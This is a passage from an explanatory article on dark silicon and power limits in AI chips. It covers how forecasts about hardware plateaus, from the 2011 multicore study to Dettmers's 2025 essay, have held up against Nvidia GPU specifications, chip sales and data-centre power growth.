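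Better software can also speed up programs without changing the hardware's peak speed. In the six months after the H100's first benchmark results, Nvidia's programmers made programs run 2.5 to 3 times as fast on the same hardware.

### The limits that gave way

The study limited every future chip to 125 W and 111 mm² of cores, or 1.13 W per mm². The H100 has a power budget of 700 W, and the largest GPU dies (single pieces of silicon) measure about 800 mm², close to the most that chipmaking equipment can print. That works out to about 0.88 W per mm². Nvidia therefore exceeded the study's power limit without increasing the power per square millimetre, because it spread 5.6 times as much power over about seven times as much silicon.

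The Blackwell generation joins two of these large dies into one GPU. Dally described this as having "cheated a little bit", because the doubling comes from selling two dies as one chip. At the H100's power density, the pair would draw about 1,400 W.

Whole systems draw more power than their GPUs alone. Nvidia's server with eight H100s uses up to 11.3 kW, or 1.4 kW per GPU including its share of processors, networking and other parts. Nvidia now packs 72 Blackwell GPUs into one cabinet, close enough together to communicate over short electrical cables. GPUs packed this densely need liquid cooling, and Dally told the 2024 workshop that pumping chilled water through the racks used little of a system's total energy.

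Buyers were willing to pay for the extra power and silicon. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell GPU, costs 5.5 times as much as the 2016 P100 after adjusting for inflation and delivers about 200 times the performance.

### Dark silicon in AI chips

Much of an AI chip is often idle, but usually for lack of work, not power. Xue and Huang simulated chips modelled on four generations of TPU. During heavy arithmetic, such as processing a long prompt, the circuits that control main memory were idle 85% of the time on average. When a language model was writing its answer, the matrix arrays were mostly idle because the chip was waiting for data from memory. These arrays take up only about 11% of the area of the TPU v4i, so most of its silicon is used for other things even when every multiplier is busy.

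These idle units are dark in Taylor's broad sense but not in the 2011 study's, because they stay switched on. They therefore keep drawing static power, which circuits use whether or not they are working. In the simulations, static power made up 30% to 72% of the energy that busy chips used. Xue and Huang proposed circuits and software that would switch idle units off for very short periods. This saved 15.5% of the energy on average and slowed programs by less than 0.5%. If the results hold for real TPUs, these chips have too little dark silicon, because they could switch off more circuits with almost no loss of speed.

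Power still limits how fast the busy units can run. Fuchs and Wentzlaff estimated that an 800 W limit would reduce the potential throughput of an 800 mm² chip at 5 nm by about 70%. Like the 2011 predictions, this is a forecast, made before 5 nm chips were on sale and based on trends from older processors and GPUs.

AI chips can stay within a power limit by running more slowly, as server processors do. Nvidia's test chip for 4-bit arithmetic runs at 1,760 MHz at 1.05 volts and at 152 MHz at 0.46 volts. Since switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, each operation at the lower setting should take about a fifth of the energy. A designer with plenty of silicon but little power can use more units at a lower voltage, which is a form of Taylor's dim silicon.

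### The remedies the authors backed

Esmaeilzadeh and his 2011 coauthors went on to work on several alternatives to multicore scaling. In 2014, St. Amant, Esmaeilzadeh, Burger and five others proposed an analog neural accelerator, which would calculate with continuous electrical signals instead of digital bits. A compiler would find parts of ordinary programs that could tolerate small errors and replace them with a neural network that gave similar answers, and the accelerator would run the network.

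Esmaeilzadeh and his colleagues were right that neural networks would suit specialised, low-precision hardware, and they argued this when few chip designers were interested in machine learning. But the demand came from people who wanted to run neural networks for their own sake, not to replace ordinary code. Approximate computing succeeded in the form of 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

The analog part has done less well. In a 2023 retrospective on the 2014 paper, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues wrote that some of its promise "has yet to be fully realized". *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 100 commercial AI accelerators, five of them analog. Most of the others are GPUs, chips like the TPU that are built around matrix units, or chips with many small cores.

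Burger also worked on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) at Microsoft. Engineers can reconfigure the circuits on these chips after manufacture, so a company can adapt them as its programs change. Reuther and colleagues leave most FPGAs to other surveys, so their list doesn't show how widely companies use them. The GPUs that came to dominate AI are also programmable, but through software. Dally argued in 2026 that this flexibility remained valuable. His example was DeepSeek V3, a language model with an unusual internal design that a chip hardwired for earlier models could not have run well.

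### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff argued in 2019 that the gains from specialisation would run out too. There are a limited number of ways to arrange a fixed number of transistors for a given task, so once designers have found the best ones, further gains must come from better transistors. To test this, they divided each chip's improvement by the improvement its transistors alone would have given. Chips for mining Bitcoin had become 510 times as fast per unit of area, but transistors accounted for a factor of 307, which left a factor of 1.7 for better design. For GPUs rendering video games, better design had contributed at most a factor of 1.6, and in some cases nothing.

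Neural networks were the exception, with better design contributing up to a sixfold gain on FPGAs within about four years. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected gains from design to level off as the field matured. Assuming that 5 nm would be the last process generation, they projected that neural networks on FPGAs would become only 2.1 to 3.4 times as fast as the best designs of the time. They cautioned that such a young field was hard to predict.

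The assumption that chips would stop shrinking at 5 nm was wrong, since manufacturers have reached 2 nm. GPUs also kept getting faster at AI. Nvidia's H100 trained some networks up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had in its first benchmark results two and a half years earlier, partly because of better software. That doesn't directly test a projection for FPGAs, but it shows that AI hardware was not yet near its limit.

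Dally's two breakdowns give some support to the underlying argument. The contribution of complex instructions hardly changed between the 1,000-fold and 5,000-fold totals. Nearly all of the increase came from halving the size of numbers to 4 bits and from adding a second die, which adds silicon rather than improving the design. Instruction overhead is now down to about 11%, so eliminating it would make a GPU only about 1.1 times as efficient. The size of numbers can't keep halving for long either. Dally said in 2024 that number formats and complex instructions were "largely mined out" and that he expected the next gains to come from sparsity.

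By his 2026 lecture, William Dally sounded more hopeful about number formats and saw room for improvement beyond 4-bit arithmetic, according to NUS Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026). *Defying Moore* makes a stronger case that design has further to go. It describes Galileo, a design that drops GPU features unnecessary for AI and moves data to each core before the core requests it. In the article's models, a 12 nm version outperforms both the 7 nm A100 and the 5 nm H100.

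## Hardware limits as arguments about AI timelines

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do nearly everything people can do. These forecasts often depend on how fast computation gets cheaper, because developers have improved AI largely by training bigger systems with more computation. "Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" (2011) makes no claim about AI timelines, but others have used dark silicon and similar limits to argue about them.

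### Computations per dollar

In October 2013, Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Esmaeilzadeh for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Muehlhauser asked why dark silicon threatened the long-running growth in computing performance, and how the industry might keep computations per dollar rising at the historical rate. He didn't ask when advanced AI would arrive, and Esmaeilzadeh didn't predict a date.

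Esmaeilzadeh argued mostly from economics. He said people buy paper towels because they run out, but buy computers because new ones are better. If chip makers could no longer turn extra transistors into cheaper computing, their business might also become an "industry of replacement". He measured progress by the price of running a million general-purpose instructions per second, which had fallen from roughly $5,000 in 1971 to about 4 cents 42 years later. That is a 125,000-fold drop, or about 32% more computing per dollar each year.

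AI chips have since beaten that rate, with performance per dollar rising 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 in Epoch AI's price series. The comparison is loose because a general-purpose instruction can serve any program, while an AI chip's rated speed measures little besides matrix arithmetic. But matrix arithmetic is what AI developers need, so a slowdown in general-purpose computing did not have to slow AI.

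Esmaeilzadeh had allowed for this outcome. He told Muehlhauser that specialisation and approximate computing, the two directions he and his co-authors had favoured, had a lot of potential. He also acknowledged his uncertainty. He said some people in industry and academia found the study too pessimistic, while device physicists had told him that the problem with transistors was dire. His own preliminary measurements suggested that the projections had been too optimistic. He had seen no technology ready to replace silicon manufacturing, but he did not rule out a breakthrough because, he said, "I firmly believe in creativity".

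The economist Robin Hanson considered a similar slowdown in *Slowing Computer Gains*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He expected hardware to keep improving, but with each improvement adding less economic value. Parallel software is harder to write, and chips with several layers of circuits would require further changes.

Hanson expected a bigger obstacle between about 2030 and 2035. Ordinary chips erase information as they compute, and thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit. Once chips reach that minimum, engineers can save more energy only with "reversible" circuits, which rarely erase anything. These circuits have to run slowly, because halving a gate's speed halves the number of bits it erases per operation. Designers would therefore have to use part of every hardware gain to run gates more slowly, leaving less for extra operations.

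Even so, Hanson doubted that the overall rate of gains would fall by more than a factor of four over half a century. For brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a brain, he expected it to fall by no more than a factor of two, because the work divides easily among processors and each can keep the memory it needs close by.

Brain emulation has not been achieved, but neural networks share the parallelism Hanson relied on. Their memory use fits his description less well, since a chip running a language model spends much of its time idle while weights load from memory. The thermodynamic limit he described is still years away by his dates.

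### Operations per joule

In 2021, a writer using the name Veedrac argued that better hardware could still improve AI considerably. According to Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Veedrac thought manufacturers could probably fit 20 to 100 times as many transistors into a given area, depending on how well they could stack layers of circuits.

A commenter objected that transistor density was the wrong measure, arguing that power already limited GPUs, so doubling the transistors without doubling their efficiency would only add dark silicon. They gave a 65% chance that GPUs and similar chips would perform about 10 times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of about 100 times. The date came from the roboticist Hans Moravec's prediction for AGI.

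Veedrac was, if anything, more pessimistic about efficiency from transistors alone, but disagreed about what this meant. Desktop GPUs run at speeds where a lot of extra power adds only a little performance. Nvidia sells the same chips in laptops, where they run at much lower power and more efficiently. A designer with more transistors could therefore run all of them a little slower. Veedrac also thought GPUs had specialised units because these did their jobs efficiently, and pointed out that several kinds could run at the same time.

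They also disagreed about cost. The commenter estimated that a high-end graphics card mining cryptocurrency earned about $8 a day and used $1 of electricity, with another $1 going to cooling. Veedrac replied that Google needed only about a tenth as much energy for cooling as for computing. Either way, energy cost much less than the hardware. Veedrac expected this to change eventually, but thought a very large project could build its own power plant.

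We can check this against Nvidia's published specifications. The A100 was Nvidia's main AI chip in 2021, and the B200 is from the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia was still selling in 2026. The speeds are peak rates without sparsity.

| | A100 | B200 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power budget | 400 W | 1,000 W | 2.5× |
| 32-bit operations per second, ordinary cores | 19.5 trillion | about 75 trillion | 3.8× |
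| 16-bit operations per second, matrix units | 312 trillion | 2,250 trillion | 7.2× |
| 16-bit operations per joule | 0.78 trillion | 2.25 trillion | 2.9× |
| Operations per joule, 16-bit on the A100 and 4-bit on the B200 | 0.78 trillion | 9 trillion | 11.5× |

At equal precision, efficiency had risen only 2.9-fold and would have to more than triple again by 2028 to reach the forecast tenfold gain. Counting the move to 4-bit numbers, efficiency had already risen tenfold. The commenter had meant to include that move, expecting only about a factor of two to come from manufacturing and a factor of five from better low-precision matrix units.

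The result still depends on the starting point. The commenter had in mind a 250 W version of the A100, and starting from that version would reduce the 11.5-fold gain to about 7. The A100 could also multiply 4-bit integers four times as fast as 16-bit numbers, so part of the gain came from making 4-bit arithmetic accurate enough to use. A 100-fold gain by 2028 looks very unlikely by any of these measures.

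The commenter was right that efficiency would constrain chip designers, but Nvidia raised the power budget 2.5-fold between these two chips. Veedrac's point about running more transistors at lower speeds is also closer to what chip designers do than the idea that ever more of a GPU is switched off.

### The smallest possible transistor

In 2022, Epoch AI published a formal model of GPU progress by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu. The model projected that the current type of GPU would stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at a peak speed of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

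"Predicting GPU Performance" (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) fits a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and finds that transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all of the progress in performance. It then extends both trends to their limits. For transistors, it assumes a hard limit of 0.7 nm, about the size of a silicon atom, and suggests that the practical limit is probably below 3 nm. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers could still add cores by using fewer transistors for each one. The lowest number of transistors per core was about 600,000 among all the GPUs in the data, and about 2.4 million among those used for machine learning. In the median projection, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and designers run out of ways to add cores in 2033.

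The model's assumptions are nearly the reverse of the 2011 study's. Esmaeilzadeh and his colleagues assumed that transistors would keep shrinking and that limited power and a shortage of parallel work would hold back performance. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu did not model heat directly and assumed that programs could use many more cores, an assumption that has held up well for neural networks.

The forecast's earliest date is 2027, so it is too soon to say whether progress will stop when predicted. In 32-bit arithmetic, chips have just reached the bottom of the predicted range. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card released in 2025, peaks at about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the B200 peaks slightly below 10¹⁴. The top of the range is almost ten times the RTX 5090's peak.

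But AI developers have little reason to watch that number, because the model excluded tensor cores, which do most of the computation in AI. With them, the B200 reaches 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits and 9 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits, which is nine times the highest ceiling in the forecast. These figures don't refute the forecast, which covered 32-bit arithmetic, but a plateau in 32-bit performance would be weak evidence of how fast AI chips could become.

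The transistor limit is also weak because the model used the labels of process generations as a stand-in for physical size. The two had once moved together, but the labels are now only names, so a manufacturer could reach "0.7 nm" without making a transistor the width of an atom. The model also left out stacked chips. Designers can add silicon side by side, too. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, has two compute dies, each as large as chipmaking equipment can print. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had anticipated this objection and answered that larger GPUs might be faster without offering more performance per dollar.

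Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines instead assumed a limit on how far the cost of computation would fall. According to Epoch AI's summary, she expected it to level off at about a millionth of its 2020 level. Her forecast allowed for specialised hardware and cheaper production as well as smaller transistors, so it could account for the gains from matrix units that were missing from the 32-bit model.

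### Have GPUs stopped improving?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, made the most direct recent argument about AI timelines based on hardware limits. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he wrote that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". He attributed the improvements since then to features that manufacturers could add only once, including tensor cores, faster memory, and 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He argued that further changes to number formats would only trade one advantage for another, and that improvements to whole racks of GPUs would run out in 2026 or 2027.

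His physical argument rests on the memory bottleneck. Smaller transistors help arithmetic much more than they help data movement, so he thought engineers could easily build a chip with an enormous peak speed but could not supply data fast enough to use it.

Dettmers then turned to the cost of scaling AI, where each equal improvement takes a multiple of the resources the previous one took. He argued that while GPUs improved exponentially, developers could pay for these improvements with roughly steady increases in spending, but that without better GPUs, spending has to grow exponentially. He predicted that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" before it became physically infeasible. He also thought the same limits would stop a very capable AI from improving itself rapidly, because it could not speed up the manufacture and testing of new memory chips.

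Part of Dettmers's conclusion has little to do with GPUs. He counted an AI as AGI only if it could also do physical work, and he expected robots to have a limited effect because data from the physical world is expensive to collect. Someone who defines AGI as software that can do office work could accept everything he wrote about chips and still expect AGI soon.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered within days. Fu also leads Together AI's work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. He argued that developers were wasting most of the hardware they already had, according to a summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). Advanced training runs often used only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and chips running finished models often used less than 10%. Better software and 4-bit training could recover some of the rest.

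Fu also called current models a lagging indicator because developers had trained the models of 2025 on older hardware, and the effect of clusters with more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had yet to appear. In a January 2026 debate with Dettmers, Fu said that AI agents could already help write GPU kernels, which he considered some of the hardest programming work (Turck, 2026, *The End of GPU Scaling?*). If so, AI could help recover the wasted speed. Dettmers was also enthusiastic about agents but disagreed with Fu about how much hardware could improve them.

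Fu's figures support Dettmers on one point. Utilisation is low partly because of the memory bottleneck that Dettmers described, which better software can ease but not remove. Developers can also gain from raising utilisation only once, because a training run that uses 20% of its chips' peak speed can become at most five times faster.

Dettmers's claim about 2018 is harder to defend. It holds only if one-off features do not count, and those features have made AI computation much cheaper. Successive one-off improvements look just like a trend until they stop, and he may be right that they are stopping. At equal precision, the B200 is only 2.9 times as efficient as the A100, and Dally had already described two of the largest sources of improvement as mostly exhausted.

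A year later, AI had not reached the plateau that Dettmers thought he saw in 2025. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, scoring above the earlier trend for reasoning models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Dettmers's deadline for the end of scaling is late 2027, so that part of his forecast remains open.

### More chips or better chips

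All of these forecasts concern individual chips or the price of computation, but the computation available for AI also depends on how many chips companies buy. Josh You reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI, the rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. At the current rate, growth would match the fivefold gain from perfect utilisation in less than two years.

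If performance per dollar were still rising 49% a year, spending would have to rise about 68% a year for total sales of computing power to grow 2.5-fold annually. This split is rough because the two estimates cover different periods, but it suggests that higher spending now contributes more to growth than better performance per dollar. With flat spending, total sales of computing power would take almost six years, rather than two and a half, to grow tenfold.

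Google's TPUs show the same pattern over a single quarter. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Their combined computing power doubled, so the average chip was only about 21% more powerful.

Peak speed can also understate what better chips contribute. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, as Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Each unit of rated speed therefore did about 1.8 times as much useful work as a year earlier. That gives some support to Fu's view that the industry had been underusing its hardware. Demand still appeared to be growing much faster than supply, according to Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*

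Spending cannot grow like this indefinitely. As of June 2026, capital spending by five of the largest buyers (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) was on course to exceed what their operations brought in by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can sustain the pace only until about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Otherwise, repeating this decade's growth in the computation used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, would take until about 2050. In this argument, hardware limits matter most after funding stops growing, because further growth in computation would then come mainly from better chips.

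### Power at data centres

The power limit that Esmaeilzadeh and his colleagues applied to a single chip now also applies to whole data centres. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre, Colossus 1, had the computing capacity of 100,000 H100s. At 1.4 kW for each GPU and its share of the server, that many H100s would need about 140 MW before cooling.

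A company that installs more GPUs than its site can power faces the dark silicon problem on a much larger scale. A site with 100 MW for its servers could run about 71,000 H100s at full power. If the company had bought 100,000, it could leave about 29,000 off or run all of them more slowly, the same choice chip designers face with cores.

Unlike the 125 W limit in the 2011 study, a site's power supply can grow. Colossus 1 doubled its computing power in less than six months, and an Amazon data centre built for Anthropic had overtaken it by June 2025, according to Epoch AI. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, as Rahman estimates, the largest site's power supply has to grow about 2.3-fold a year to sustain that rate. A delay in building power lines or generators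 would therefore slow the growth of the largest sites long before chips reached any physical limit.
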